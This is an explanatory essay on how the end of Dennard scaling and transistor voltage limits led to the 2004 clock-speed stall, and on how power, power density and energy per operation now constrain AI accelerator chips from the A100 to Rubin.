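# The End of Dennard Scaling and Power-Density Limits on AI Accelerators

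## How chips turn power into heat, and what counts as a wall

Dennard scaling is a rule for shrinking transistors, the tiny switches in computer chips, that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. If a transistor's dimensions and voltages shrink by the same factor, the power per unit of chip area stays constant. For about thirty years, chipmakers followed the rule closely enough that each generation ran faster than the last without giving off more heat than ordinary cooling could remove. In the early 2000s, voltages nearly stopped falling. Clock speeds, which had climbed for decades, levelled off below 4 billion cycles per second, and manufacturers turned to processors with several cores.

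Heat has become a pressing concern again with AI accelerators, the data-centre chips that do the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. NVIDIA, their largest designer, rated its leading model at 400 watts in 2020 and 1,000 watts in 2024. Limits on cooling, power delivery or memory might stall AI hardware as heat stalled clock speeds. To judge whether they will, we first need to know how a chip turns electricity into heat.

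### From a switch to the power equation

A transistor passes or blocks current depending on the voltage at its control terminal, the gate. Above a certain gate voltage, the threshold voltage, it conducts; below that it mostly does not. A few transistors wired together make a logic circuit, and logic circuits do arithmetic. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, count 368 transistors in a simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. (CMOS is the circuit style of nearly all digital chips.)

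Every gate, and every wire leading to it, stores charge like a capacitor. The circuit charges this capacitance, *C*, to the supply voltage, *V*, to write a 1 and drains it to ground to write a 0. Each cycle of charging and draining takes *CV*² joules from the supply, and half of that becomes heat in each step. Almost none of the energy stays stored in the chip, so a chip that draws 700 watts gives off about 700 watts of heat.

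The power of a whole chip follows by adding up all this charging and draining. Atienza, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management*, give the standard form, here with its two parts joined:

$$P = \alpha\, C\, V^2 f + I_{\text{leak}} V$$

The first part is switching power. *C* is now the capacitance of all the gates and wires on the chip, and *f* is the clock frequency, the number of cycles per second. The activity factor α is the share of the capacitance that charges in an average cycle. It is low because most of a chip is not switching at any instant; Ho and colleagues put it at around 10 percent in practical devices. Some texts, including IBM's *Power Tutorial* (2005), put a factor of one half in front of the switching term, a convention that counts each change of state, up or down, as a separate event. The tutorial also adds a small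 term for current that can run straight from the supply to ground in the middle of a switch.

Much of *C* comes from wires. A centimetre of on-chip wire has a capacitance of about 2 trillionths of a farad, which hardly changes as transistors shrink, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. According to estimates collected by Ho and colleagues, sending one bit across a chip takes around 600 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while a 16-bit arithmetic operation takes around 150.

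The second part of the equation is leakage, the current that trickles through transistors meant to be off. Leakage falls exponentially as the threshold voltage rises. In a worked example, *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) cuts leakage a hundredfold by raising the threshold about 160 millivolts, or tenfold for every 80. Leakage also increases with temperature, so the heat it produces causes more leakage.

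Leakage's share of a chip's power depends on the design. Ho and colleagues calculate 520 watts of leakage for an H100 (NVIDIA's leading chip of 2022) by multiplying a typical leakage of 10 billionths of an ampere per transistor by a supply of 0.65 volts and by the chip's 80 billion transistors. That is too high for a working H100, whose total power budget is 700 watts, and they also cite a 2014 measurement that put leakage below 2 percent of a processor's energy. But designers cannot ignore even such a small current when it flows through billions of transistors. They don't try to eliminate it entirely, because accepting some leakage allows a low threshold voltage, which lets a circuit reach the same speed at a lower supply voltage. Horowitz and colleagues put the best compromise at a leakage of about 30 percent of active power.

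### What slowing down buys

A higher supply voltage pushes more current through each transistor, so wires charge sooner and the clock can run faster. Lowering the voltage requires a slower clock. Within the normal operating range, frequency is roughly proportional to voltage. Since switching power is proportional to frequency and to the square of voltage, it grows roughly with the cube of either when the two change together.

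A chip that uses 500 watts for switching will use about half as much if its voltage and frequency both fall by 20 percent. Switching power is proportional to frequency and to the square of voltage, so it falls to 0.8² × 0.8 = 0.512 of its old value, or 256 watts. The chip does 80 percent as much work in the same time, so each operation takes 36 percent less energy. If only the frequency fell by 20 percent, switching power would fall to 400 watts and each operation would take as much energy as before.

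If the job can be split in two, two of the slowed chips do 1.6 times the work of the original while drawing 512 watts. Horowitz and colleagues describe the same tradeoff, using two arithmetic units at half rate in place of one at full rate. Conversely, running a chip 20 percent faster takes 73 percent more power.

The rule that power rises with the cube of speed is a textbook idealisation, and accelerators on sale depart from it. *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* (Smith, 2024) lists two versions of one chip, the B200 at 1,000 watts and the B100 at 700 watts with about 78 percent of the B200's speed. A cubic law would have put the B100 near 475 watts. Across these two ratings, power grows with speed raised to an exponent of about 1.4, probably because leakage and memory power do not shrink in step with the arithmetic clock, and because voltage has little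 room left to fall.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* relays an unofficial account that NVIDIA raised the power rating of Rubin, its 2026 chip, from 1,800 to 2,300 watts to stay ahead of a competitor. If all of the added power went to raising the clock speed, the 28 percent increase would make the chip 9 percent faster by the cubic law, or 19 percent faster by the B100's ratio. Some of the added power would go to faster memory instead.

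### Power, power density and energy per operation

People who call a chip "hot" or "inefficient" may mean any of three quantities. Total power, in watts, is what the power supply must deliver and the cooling must remove. Manufacturers specify a sustained level, the thermal design power (TDP), above which the chip slows its clock. Power density, in watts per square centimetre, is the rate at which heat must pass through each unit area of silicon. Energy per operation, in joules per multiplication or addition, determines how much computing a given electricity supply can support.

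A chip can improve on one of these and get worse on another. The ratings and 16-bit speeds in the table come from Smith, and the die areas (a die is the bare piece of silicon) come from a presentation by Tirumala and Wong (2024) of NVIDIA. The density and energy columns are calculated by dividing these figures.

| Chip | TDP (W) | Die area (mm²) | Power density (W/cm²) | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Energy per operation (picojoules) |
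|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 400 | 826 | 48 | 312 | 1.28 |
| H100 (2022) | 700 | 814 | 86 | 990 | 0.71 |
| B200 (2024) | 1,000 | over 1,600 | under 63 | 2,250 | 0.44 |

From the A100 to the H100, energy per operation fell by 45 percent, but total power rose by three quarters and power density by slightly more, which made the H100 harder to cool. From the H100 to the B200, total power rose again, but density fell by more than a quarter because NVIDIA spread the heat over two dies. These densities are rough because a module's power rating includes the memory beside the processor dies, and because the heat from a die concentrates in hot spots. The energy figures assume peak speed, which real programs seldom reach, so they usually understate the energy used per operation.

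Energy per operation also means little unless the number format is specified. A 4-bit multiplication needs far fewer transistors than a 16-bit one, and a designer can favour one format at the expense of another. NVIDIA rates its Blackwell chip at up to 1,200 watts and the later Blackwell Ultra at up to 1,400. The Ultra performs 50 percent more 4-bit operations per second but the same number of 8-bit operations. It therefore uses 22 percent less energy per 4-bit operation and 17 percent more per 8-bit operation.

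Rubin may continue the pattern. NVIDIA lists it at 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the unofficial power figure of 2,300 watts is right, each of those operations takes 0.58 picojoules, more than on the B200, and each 8-bit operation takes about 40 percent less energy than on the B200.

### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and Koomey's law

People often use "Moore's law" to refer to three different regularities. Moore's law proper is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Dennard scaling is the rule that shrinking dimensions and voltages together keeps power density constant. Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, is the observation that the number of computations per joule doubles at a steady interval.

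Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* gives a doubling time for efficiency of 1.6 years over the history of computing and 2.6 years after 2000. Over a decade, efficiency grows 76-fold at the first rate and 14-fold at the second. Koomey ties the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling in "2000 or so", while Atienza and colleagues date the breakdown to around 2005. The dates differ partly because supply voltages began to level off some years before clock speeds did, and either change can be used to mark the end.

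Estimates of how quickly AI chips are becoming more energy-efficient differ. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, which matches 40 percent a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the 40 percent but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would be only 29 percent a year. The three chips in the table fit the slower rate. From the A100 to the B200, operations per joule grew 2.9-fold in four years, or about 30 percent a year. That is close to the post-2000 trend for computers in general.

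### Five levels at which a limit can bind

Heat and power limit the transistor, chip, package, rack and cluster, and easing the limit at one level often shifts the problem to the next.

Voltage is the limit for a transistor, because too much current leaks if the threshold voltage is too low. A chip is also limited by how much heat each square centimetre of silicon can pass to whatever cools it. Spreading the heat over a bigger die would help, but the machines that print chips expose only a little over 800 square millimetres at a time. NVIDIA's largest dies stayed between 814 and 826 square millimetres over three generations.

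A package is an assembly of one or more dies and their memory. The B200 joins two dies and eight stacks of memory in one package, which lowers the power density on each die but raises the current the package must carry. Delivering 1,000 watts at 0.7 volts takes more than 1,400 amperes.

Packages go into racks, which are cabinets with shared power and cooling. A Rubin rack holds 72 accelerators and 36 conventional processors, so at the reported 2,300 watts each, the accelerators alone would draw 166 kilowatts. Racks make up a cluster, which may fill one or more buildings. At that scale, the limit is the electricity a site can get. The largest AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

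A cluster's power supply can limit its chips well before they reach their own limits. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin accelerators, which is 2,500 watts per accelerator, including its share of the power for conventional processors, networking and everything else on the site's supply. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that accelerators take only about 40 percent of the power in AI data centres. At its unofficial rating of 2,300 watts, a Rubin would leave only 200 watts for the rest, so unless that rating is wrong, the operator of such a site presumably runs the chips below the power they can handle.

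### Three things people call a wall

In the strictest sense, a wall is a physical limit on performance that no design can pass. The usual example is Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat (about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. A switch that has to work reliably needs perhaps ten to a hundred times as much energy, and the wires need still more. From such energy requirements, Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional CMOS chips could reach 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, roughly two hundred times the efficiency of 2023 chips. They aim only for the right order of magnitude and exclude reversible circuits, which would recover part of the switching energy.

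People often use "wall" to mean a point where progress slows and then continues at the slower rate. Growth in the energy efficiency described by Koomey's law slowed this way around 2000. Efficiency kept improving, but a forecast based on the earlier rate would have been badly wrong within ten years.

A cost wall is the point at which going on costs more than buyers will pay. Energy is part of that cost, and Horowitz and colleagues show how steeply energy use can climb. For a basic circuit of the time, they calculate the extra energy needed for a small gain in speed at different supply voltages, with the threshold voltage optimized for each. The same gain takes about 60 times as much extra energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts. Both voltages are physically possible, but a circuit that runs more slowly needs more silicon to do the same work. Horowitz and colleagues offer this as one reason why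 industry had not widely adopted very parallel, very low-voltage designs.

Clock speeds stalled in 2004 because faster chips, though still physically possible, would have run too hot to be practical. Threshold voltages could not keep falling without excessive leakage, so supply voltages stopped falling too. The insulating layer under the transistor's gate had also stopped thinning in 2003, at about 1.2 nanometres, or three to four atomic layers. Keast (2006), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, blamed this halt for the "4-GHz barrier". From then on, lower voltages could offset little of the extra heat from a faster clock. Power density had already risen thirtyfold since the mid-1980s, largely because designers had raised clock speeds faster than transistors improved.

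Designers could still have built faster circuits, but according to Horowitz and colleagues, the fastest circuit they could make would almost certainly dissipate too much power. How much is too much depends on who is paying. A 2.8-gigahertz Pentium 4, a common desktop processor of those years, gave off at most 85 watts. AI companies now buy 1,000-watt modules by the hundred thousand and pay to cool them.

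## Dennard scaling and the voltage floor that ended it

Dennard scaling began as a way to keep small transistors working, and constant power density was a by-product. In the early 1970s, new methods of printing circuits were expected to draw lines five to ten times finer than the standard method could. But a transistor that was simply drawn smaller did not switch off properly. Current flows from a transistor's source terminal to its drain terminal through the channel, a strip of silicon under the gate. The source and drain also affect the silicon around them, and in a short channel this effect extends well under the gate. This lowers the threshold voltage, so the transistor conducts when it should be off.

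Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, showed how to avoid this. (A MOSFET is the kind of transistor used in nearly all digital chips.)

### The rule and its first test

Dennard scaling divides the transistor's voltages and all its dimensions, including the thickness of the insulator under the gate, by the same factor, κ. The concentration of dopants, the impurity atoms that help set how far the influence of the source and drain extends, must rise by the same factor. Because an electric field is a voltage divided by a distance, the field stays the same at every corresponding point, and electrons travel as fast as before over a shorter path.

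The effect on heat follows in a few steps:

- Capacitance falls by κ. It is proportional to the gate's area, which falls by κ², divided by the insulator's thickness, which falls by κ.
- Current falls by κ. It is proportional to the square of the voltage, which falls by κ², divided by the insulator's thickness. The ratio of the channel's width to its length also matters, but it does not change.
- Delay falls by κ. A circuit's delay is the time its current takes to move the stored charge, *CV*/*I*. The charge falls by κ² and the current by κ.
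- Power per transistor, *VI*, falls by κ².
- The number of transistors per unit area rises by κ².

Power density is the product of the last two quantities, so it stays constant. Dennard and colleagues concluded that even with many more circuits on a chip, "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged". The switching-power formula, *CV*²*f*, gives the same result. The energy of one switch, *CV*², falls by a factor of κ³, and the lower voltage accounts for κ² of that.

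To test the rule, Dennard and colleagues started with a typical commercial transistor, with a channel 5 micrometres long and a gate insulator 1000 ångström (100 nanometres) thick. They scaled it down by κ = 5, to a 1-micrometre channel and a 200-ångström insulator, then made both versions and measured how current varied with voltage. When they divided the voltage and current scales by five, the small transistor's curves nearly matched the large one's. Its threshold voltage was also five times lower.

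They thought the exact match in current was partly luck, because they did not know the channel lengths precisely. Better measurements on larger devices showed that electrons moved about 10 percent less freely in the more heavily doped silicon. They tested only single transistors and calculated the results for whole circuits, including constant power density.

The same calculations showed that scaling was worse for wires than for transistors. A wire that shrinks in every dimension has κ times the resistance, and a signal takes as long as before to cross it, while the transistors at either end get faster. The current per unit of cross-section also rises by a factor of κ, which wears the metal out sooner.

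### One generation worked three ways

Each new chip generation traditionally shrank dimensions by a factor of about 1.4, which halved each transistor's area. The table shows one such step under different assumptions about voltage and clock frequency. All figures are multiples of the previous generation's values.

| | Voltage falls, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage and clock fixed |
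|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Transistors per unit area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Power density | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Switching per second per unit area | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2 |

Under full Dennard scaling, a chip of the same size does 2.8 times as much switching without giving off more heat. If the voltage stays fixed, the same increase in switching doubles the heat. If the clock speed also stays fixed, the chip still gives off 40 percent more heat per square centimetre, unless some of the new transistors stay idle.

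At constant voltage, this doubling compounds to a fourfold rise in power density over two generations, as Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) projected in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*. The rise could be steeper, because a fixed voltage strengthens the field and speeds up transistors by a factor of more than 1.4 per generation. Kogge (2011), in *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, calculates that a clock that kept pace with the transistors would multiply power density by κ³, or 2.8, per generation.

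Chipmakers had held the voltage constant before. According to Horowitz and colleagues, processors ran at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, while the smallest features on a chip shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5. This was feasible because the industry had just moved to CMOS circuits, which used about a tenth of the power of the older style. After that, the supply voltage fell roughly in line with feature size, at 10 volts per micrometre, which gives 2.5 volts at 0.25 micrometres and 1.3 volts at 0.13. Dennard and colleagues found in 2006 that, over a longer period, voltage had scaled with the square root of channel length, so electric fields had been getting stronger. The industry approximated strict Dennard scaling for about a decade.

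### Why the threshold voltage stopped falling

Supply voltage cannot fall very far on its own. The current that drives a circuit depends on the difference between the supply voltage and the threshold voltage, so both have to fall together for the circuit to get faster.

Suppose a chip has a 1.2-volt supply and a 0.3-volt threshold, and the next generation shrinks its dimensions by a factor of 1.4. If both voltages fall by the same factor, circuits become 40 percent faster. If only the supply falls, to 0.86 volts, the difference between supply and threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.56 volts. By the 1974 equation for current, the circuits would then be only about 5 percent faster. In very short transistors, current falls less steeply as that difference shrinks, but the circuits would still be only about 20 percent faster.

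The threshold stopped falling because of heat in the silicon itself. A transistor that is off presents electrons in the source with an energy barrier. Electrons have a spread of thermal energies, and a few have enough to get over. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises, so the leakage through a transistor with its gate at zero volts is

$$I_{\text{off}} \propto 10^{-V_t/S}, \qquad S = n\,\frac{kT}{q}\,\ln 10$$

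Here *V*ₜ is the threshold voltage and *S* is the change in gate voltage that changes the current tenfold. The thermal voltage, *kT*/*q*, is Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature, divided by the charge of an electron. It is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. The factor *n* is 1 if all of a change in gate voltage reaches the channel, and greater than 1 if some of it is lost to the silicon underneath. For a perfect gate, where *n* is 1, *S* is about 60 millivolts at room temperature. Horowitz and colleagues use 80 millivolts, a third above this ideal.

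*S* does not shrink when the transistor does. For a long time this hardly mattered. The commercial transistor that Dennard's team started from had a threshold of about 2 volts. Current below threshold falls tenfold for every 80 millivolts, so leakage in the off state was negligible, at 25 powers of ten below the current at threshold. With a threshold of 0.4 volts, a transistor that is off passes a hundred-thousandth of the current it passes at threshold. Halving the threshold to 0.2 volts multiplies the leakage by about 300.

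Dennard and colleagues reported the problem in 1974, noting that their transistors' behaviour below threshold did not scale and that *S* was the same for the small device as for the large one. They considered dividing the absolute temperature by κ too, which for κ = 5 would mean running the chip at about 60 kelvin, or −213 °C. But electrons move more freely in cold silicon, so current would no longer have followed the scaling rule, and they wanted devices that worked at room temperature. They were mainly worried about dynamic memory, which stores each bit as a small charge that leakage drains away.

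The online essay *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* describes a later, more specific paper from 1995, in which Davari, Dennard and Shahidi gave guidelines for scaling until 2004. The paper had a subsection on the "Nonscalability of the Threshold Voltage" and also discussed current passing through the gate insulator. The three expected both problems to remain fairly minor until 2004, which was about right.

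Working chips run hotter than room temperature, which raises both figures. At 100 °C, the ideal 60 millivolts becomes 74, and 80 becomes 100. Dennard and colleagues also reported in 2006 that leakage varied tenfold across a manufacturer's output, equivalent to a threshold difference of about 100 millivolts at high temperature. They estimated that raising every threshold by 100 millivolts to keep the leakiest chips within limits doubles the energy per operation at a given speed.

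They also reconsidered cooling. Test circuits designed to run at −50 °C had a power-delay product 2.5 times lower than that of ordinary circuits at 100 °C. That figure excludes the refrigerator's power, and chips cooled this way had never been widely used outside a few mainframes.

### How much leakage to accept

The thermal voltage explains why leakage rises so fast as the threshold voltage falls, but designers choose the threshold itself. They weigh the extra leakage of a lower threshold against the switching power that a lower supply voltage saves.

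The table illustrates the tradeoff for a hypothetical circuit with a 1.2-volt supply, a 0.4-volt threshold, and leakage equal to a thousandth of its switching power. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that raising the threshold by 50 percent requires a supply voltage roughly 40 percent higher to maintain speed. The table assumes the same proportion when both voltages are lowered, with leakage current rising tenfold for every 80-millivolt drop in threshold. Power is given as a percentage of the original switching power.

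| Threshold (V) | Supply (V) | Switching power | Leakage power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.20 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.32 | 1.01 | 71 | 0.8 | 71 |
| 0.24 | 0.82 | 46 | 7 | 53 |
| 0.16 | 0.62 | 27 | 52 | 79 |

Lowering the threshold voltage from 0.40 to 0.24 volts multiplies leakage power by 68 but still cuts total power nearly in half. Lowering it another 80 millivolts reverses much of that reduction. Total power is lowest at a threshold slightly below 0.24 volts, where leakage is about a quarter of switching power.

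A quarter is close to the optimum of about 30 percent that Horowitz and colleagues take from a fuller analysis by Nose and Sakurai. The exact share matters little, since anything from 20 to 100 percent changes total energy by less than 10 percent. Much of the growth in leakage in the early 2000s was therefore deliberate, and a chip with almost no leakage would have used more power for the same speed.

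A designer at this optimum has no reason to lower the threshold voltage further just because the transistors have shrunk. Dennard and colleagues judged that high-performance chips had reached this optimum by the 90-nanometre generation, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts. Lowering both the supply and threshold voltages again in the next generation would have raised total power for the same performance.

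The voltage floor applies to fast circuits, since the supply voltage can still be lowered if the circuit runs slower. For a simple 90-nanometre circuit at 80 °C, Horowitz and colleagues calculate a best threshold voltage of 182 millivolts with a 1-volt supply, 189 millivolts with a 0.7-volt supply, and 321 millivolts with a 0.55-volt supply. The best threshold rises sharply at the lowest supply voltage because each operation takes longer, which gives the circuit more time to leak, and because the leakage is larger relative to the reduced switching energy.

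The voltage floor is higher for circuits that are often idle. If a unit works only 1 percent of the time but stays powered on, its leakage must be a hundred times lower to stay in the same proportion to its switching energy. That requires a threshold voltage about 160 millivolts higher and a supply voltage about 40 percent higher, which roughly doubles the energy of each operation. Designers can avoid much of this increase by cutting power to idle units.

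### The gate insulator runs out of atoms

Dennard scaling also required a thinner gate insulator in every generation. The gate and the channel act like the two plates of a capacitor, and the thinner the layer between them, the more firmly the gate controls the channel. The silicon dioxide layer was once about 100 nanometres thick. It stopped thinning at 1.2 nanometres, which Intel engineers Bohr, Chau and colleagues (2007) describe in *The High-k Solution* as only five atoms thick.

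At that thickness, electrons get through by quantum tunnelling. An electron behaves as a wave that gives the probability of finding it in each place. The wave is wider than the insulator, so an electron on the gate side has some chance of appearing on the channel side even without enough energy to climb over the barrier. Unlike leakage from source to drain, this current depends on the insulator's thickness rather than on the threshold voltage. Bohr and colleagues date its appearance to chips made in 2001. In processors from 2003, it was about 100 times as strong.

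The remedy was an insulator that could be made thicker, which steeply reduces tunnelling, without weakening the gate's control. That control depends on capacitance per unit area, which is proportional to *k*/*t*, where *t* is the insulator's thickness and *k*, its dielectric constant, measures how well the material concentrates an electric field. Silicon dioxide has a *k* of about 4, so a material with a *k* of 20 could be five times as thick and give the gate the same control.

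Finding such a "high-k" material took years. For the first two, every candidate that Intel tried worked poorly, because charge got stuck in tiny gaps on uneven surfaces. Depositing the material one layer of atoms at a time fixed that, and compounds of hafnium and zirconium were the best candidates. But transistors made with them were slow and hard to turn on. The insulator's vibrations disturbed electrons in the channel, and the usual silicon gate held too few electrons to screen out those vibrations. Intel replaced the silicon gate with a metal one, and in 2007 began selling processors with hafnium-based insulators and metal gates.

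The new materials nearly eliminated tunnelling as a source of heat. Mistry, Allen and colleagues at Intel reported in *A 45nm Logic Technology with High-k + Metal Gate Transistors* that current through the gate fell more than 25-fold in one of the two types of CMOS transistor and 1,000-fold in the other. The new layer gave the gate as much control as 1.0 nanometre of silicon dioxide would, so the insulator was scaling again, though only slightly.

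Thinning the gate insulator further offered less gain than its thickness alone suggested, because the electrons in the channel sit slightly below the silicon surface, and that extra distance from the gate adds to the insulator's effective thickness. In a 2006 simulation by Dennard and colleagues, a high-k layer equivalent to 0.5 nanometres of silicon dioxide behaved as if it were equivalent to about 0.95 nanometres.

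High-k materials did not change the thermal voltage, so electrons still got over the barrier between source and drain. The Intel engineers acknowledged in IEEE Spectrum (2007) that this leakage had roughly tripled with each generation for many years, and by then it was a noticeable part of a processor's power. The supply voltage barely fell. Mistry and colleagues tested the new 45-nanometre circuits at 1.1 volts, compared with 1.2 volts for the previous generation. The voltage would have been 0.86 volts under full Dennard scaling and 0.45 volts under the old trend of 10 volts per micrometre.

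### What new transistor shapes recovered

Chipmakers have changed the transistor's shape to give the gate better control of the channel, which can bring *S* closer to 60 millivolts. In a flat transistor, the gate acts on the channel only from above, and the silicon below also has some influence. Intel explained that this influence makes the transistor turn off less sharply when it presented its replacement, the fin transistor, which raises the channel into a thin ridge with the gate on three sides.

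Intel's 22-nanometre fin transistors came close to the thermal limit. Jan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2012) reported that a tenfold change in current took a change of less than 65 millivolts in gate voltage. A sharper turn-off allows a lower threshold voltage with the same leakage. Semiconductor Digest's *Intel details 22nm trigate SoC process at IEDM* (2012) cites Intel's figures of a 100 to 200 millivolt reduction in threshold voltage and a reduction of about 40 percent in switching power. The speed gain was larger at lower voltage. According to Real World Tech's *Intel's 22nm Tri-Gate Transistors*, the new transistors were 18 percent faster than their flat predecessors at 1 volt and 37 percent faster at 0.7 volts.

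These gains cannot be repeated indefinitely, because a slope of 65 millivolts is already within about 5 of the room-temperature limit. Every further shrink weakens the gate's control of the channel again, so new transistor shapes are needed just to stay near that limit. The latest shape, the gate-all-around transistor, runs the channel through the gate as a stack of thin ribbons. Intel (2026) reports that it allows a lower threshold, and that processor cores built with it run about 30 percent faster at around 0.5 volts than cores built with fins. Part of that gain may come from delivering power through the back of the chip, a change made at the same time that reduces voltage loss.

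Supply voltages have still changed little. For Intel's 18A process, its newest in 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Intel details next-gen 18A fab tech* lists 25 percent more performance than the previous process at 1.1 volts and 18 percent more at 0.75. Material from the VLSI Symposium (2026) compared the improved version, 18A-P, with the original, again at 0.75 volts. A 2013 industry roadmap was fairly accurate. As reproduced in Kogge's lecture slides, it put high-performance supplies at 1.8 volts in 2000, 1.1 in 2005, 0.8 in 2015 and 0.7 in 2024.

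Another reason supply voltages stopped falling quickly, according to Kogge, is the need to keep on-chip memory cells stable. Each cell relies on a balance between a few very small transistors, and random differences between them can upset that balance when the voltage is low.

Supply voltage has fallen from 1.2 volts in the mid-2000s to 0.75 volts now, cutting the energy a transistor uses to switch by a factor of about 2.6. Full Dennard scaling would have achieved the same voltage reduction in under three years. At one generation every two years, it would have brought the supply to about 0.04 volts by now, less than it takes to change a transistor's current tenfold at room temperature.

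Measurements of switching energy show the slowdown. Trend lines in Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* imply that the energy of one switch halved every 1.3 years at first and every 3.2 years later. Full Dennard scaling, with a generation every two years, also predicts a halving every 1.3 years. The match is probably partly luck, because voltages stayed at 5 volts for a long time. At a fixed voltage, only the smaller capacitance would reduce the energy, which would halve every four years.

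## The clock-speed stall and the turn to multicore chips

Processors were getting hotter even while supply voltages were still falling, because clocks sped up faster than transistors did. Under Dennard scaling, each generation of transistors switches about 1.4 times as fast as the one before, but clock frequency roughly doubled per generation. *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001) reports that the clock frequency of Intel's leading processors rose about 50-fold over the previous decade, with a factor of about 13 from better manufacturing and a factor of 4 from design changes.

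### How clocks outran transistors

Much of the gain from design came from deeper pipelines. The time between clock ticks must be long enough for a signal to pass through the logic gates between two latches, the small circuits that store a result until the next tick. Pipelining splits the work of an instruction into stages separated by latches, so the processor can start a new instruction at each tick while earlier ones move through later stages. More stages mean fewer gates per stage, so the clock can run faster with the same transistors.

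Suppose an instruction has to pass through 200 gates in a row, and the latch at each pipeline stage adds a delay equal to 3 gates. With 10 stages, a clock tick lasts 23 gate delays. With 20 stages it lasts 13, so the clock runs 77 percent faster. With 40 stages it lasts 8, so the clock runs another 63 percent faster than with 20. Each doubling gains less because the latches take up a growing share of the tick, from 13 percent with 10 stages to 38 percent with 40. Doubling the stages also doubles the number of latches, which use energy at every tick.

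Intel's Pentium 4, launched in 2000, had a 20-stage pipeline, twice as many stages as its predecessor. The 2004 version, code-named Prescott, had about 31 stages, according to AnandTech.

A deep pipeline wastes more work when the processor guesses wrong about what comes next. Almost a fifth of a typical program's instructions are branches, where the next step depends on a result that the processor may not have yet, so it has to guess. After a wrong guess, Prescott had to discard up to 31 stages of work. Processors also lost more work while waiting for memory. A processor could once have carried out a few instructions during one read from main memory, but by 2001 Gelsinger put the number in the hundreds.

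Raising clock speeds was therefore an inefficient way to improve performance. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Continuing Moore's Law*, Borkar (2003) compared two Intel processors. A notebook processor at 1.6 to 1.7 gigahertz ran integer programs about as fast as a 2.4-gigahertz Pentium 4, but drew 22 watts instead of 60 to 70.

Switching power is proportional to frequency, so the fourfold gain from design would have quadrupled power density in a decade even if voltages had followed Dennard scaling exactly. Horowitz and colleagues found a thirtyfold rise since the mid-1980s, which also reflects circuits and transistor sizes tuned for speed. Chipmakers could tolerate this for a long time because their chips produced so little heat just after the move to CMOS.

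### From 10 gigahertz to two cores

On 28 August 2001, the day after Intel launched a 2-gigahertz Pentium 4, company executive Paul Otellini told developers that the design would scale to 10 gigahertz over its lifetime (*Keynote Transcript*, 2001). A prototype on stage ran at 3.5 gigahertz. In the same speech, Otellini introduced a low-power notebook processor, code-named Banias, as a way through the "so-called power wall", which Intel was then describing as a problem for notebooks.

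The plan seemed to work for another year. By November 2002 the Pentium 4 had reached 3.06 gigahertz, double its speed of two years earlier, and Intel had demonstrated one at 4.7 gigahertz. A year later the fastest Pentium 4s ran at 3.2 gigahertz and drew about 75 watts at 1.4 volts.

Intel launched Prescott, its first Pentium 4 with 90-nanometre transistors, on 2 February 2004 (Intel, 2004). Smaller transistors had usually brought lower power, but by then the supply voltage could hardly fall further. AnandTech reports that Intel expected Prescott to reach 5 gigahertz and its successors to come close to 10. After many revisions, Prescott reached 3.8 gigahertz, at up to 115 watts. Leakage accounted for an estimated 35 to 50 percent of that power.

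The optimum described by Horowitz and colleagues suggests that leakage, which got much of the blame, was only part of the heat problem. A leakage share of 35 to 50 percent of total power equals 54 to 100 percent of switching power. That is well above the optimum of about 30 percent, but total energy in this range is still less than 10 percent above its minimum. If their general analysis holds for Prescott, an ideal threshold voltage would have saved at most about 10 watts. The rest of the heat came from running a large, complex processor very fast at a voltage that could not be lowered.

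In May 2004 Intel cancelled Prescott's successor, Tejas, and a related server chip, Jayhawk, both due in 2005. *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon* (Burt, 2004) reported that Intel would instead bring forward processors with two cores, or complete processing units, on one piece of silicon. *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* (R&D World) reported that these would arrive 12 to 18 months earlier than planned.

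In IT World Canada, an Intel spokesman denied that engineering or manufacturing difficulties led the company to cancel Tejas. But Otellini, by then Intel's president, confirmed that "thermal considerations" were a reason, and added, in CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*, "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W." The two accounts could both be true if Intel was able to make Tejas but not to cool it in an ordinary desktop computer. CRN also relayed a report that Tejas would have drawn about 100 watts. That figure alone would not explain the cancellation, since Intel sold a 115-watt Prescott later the same year.

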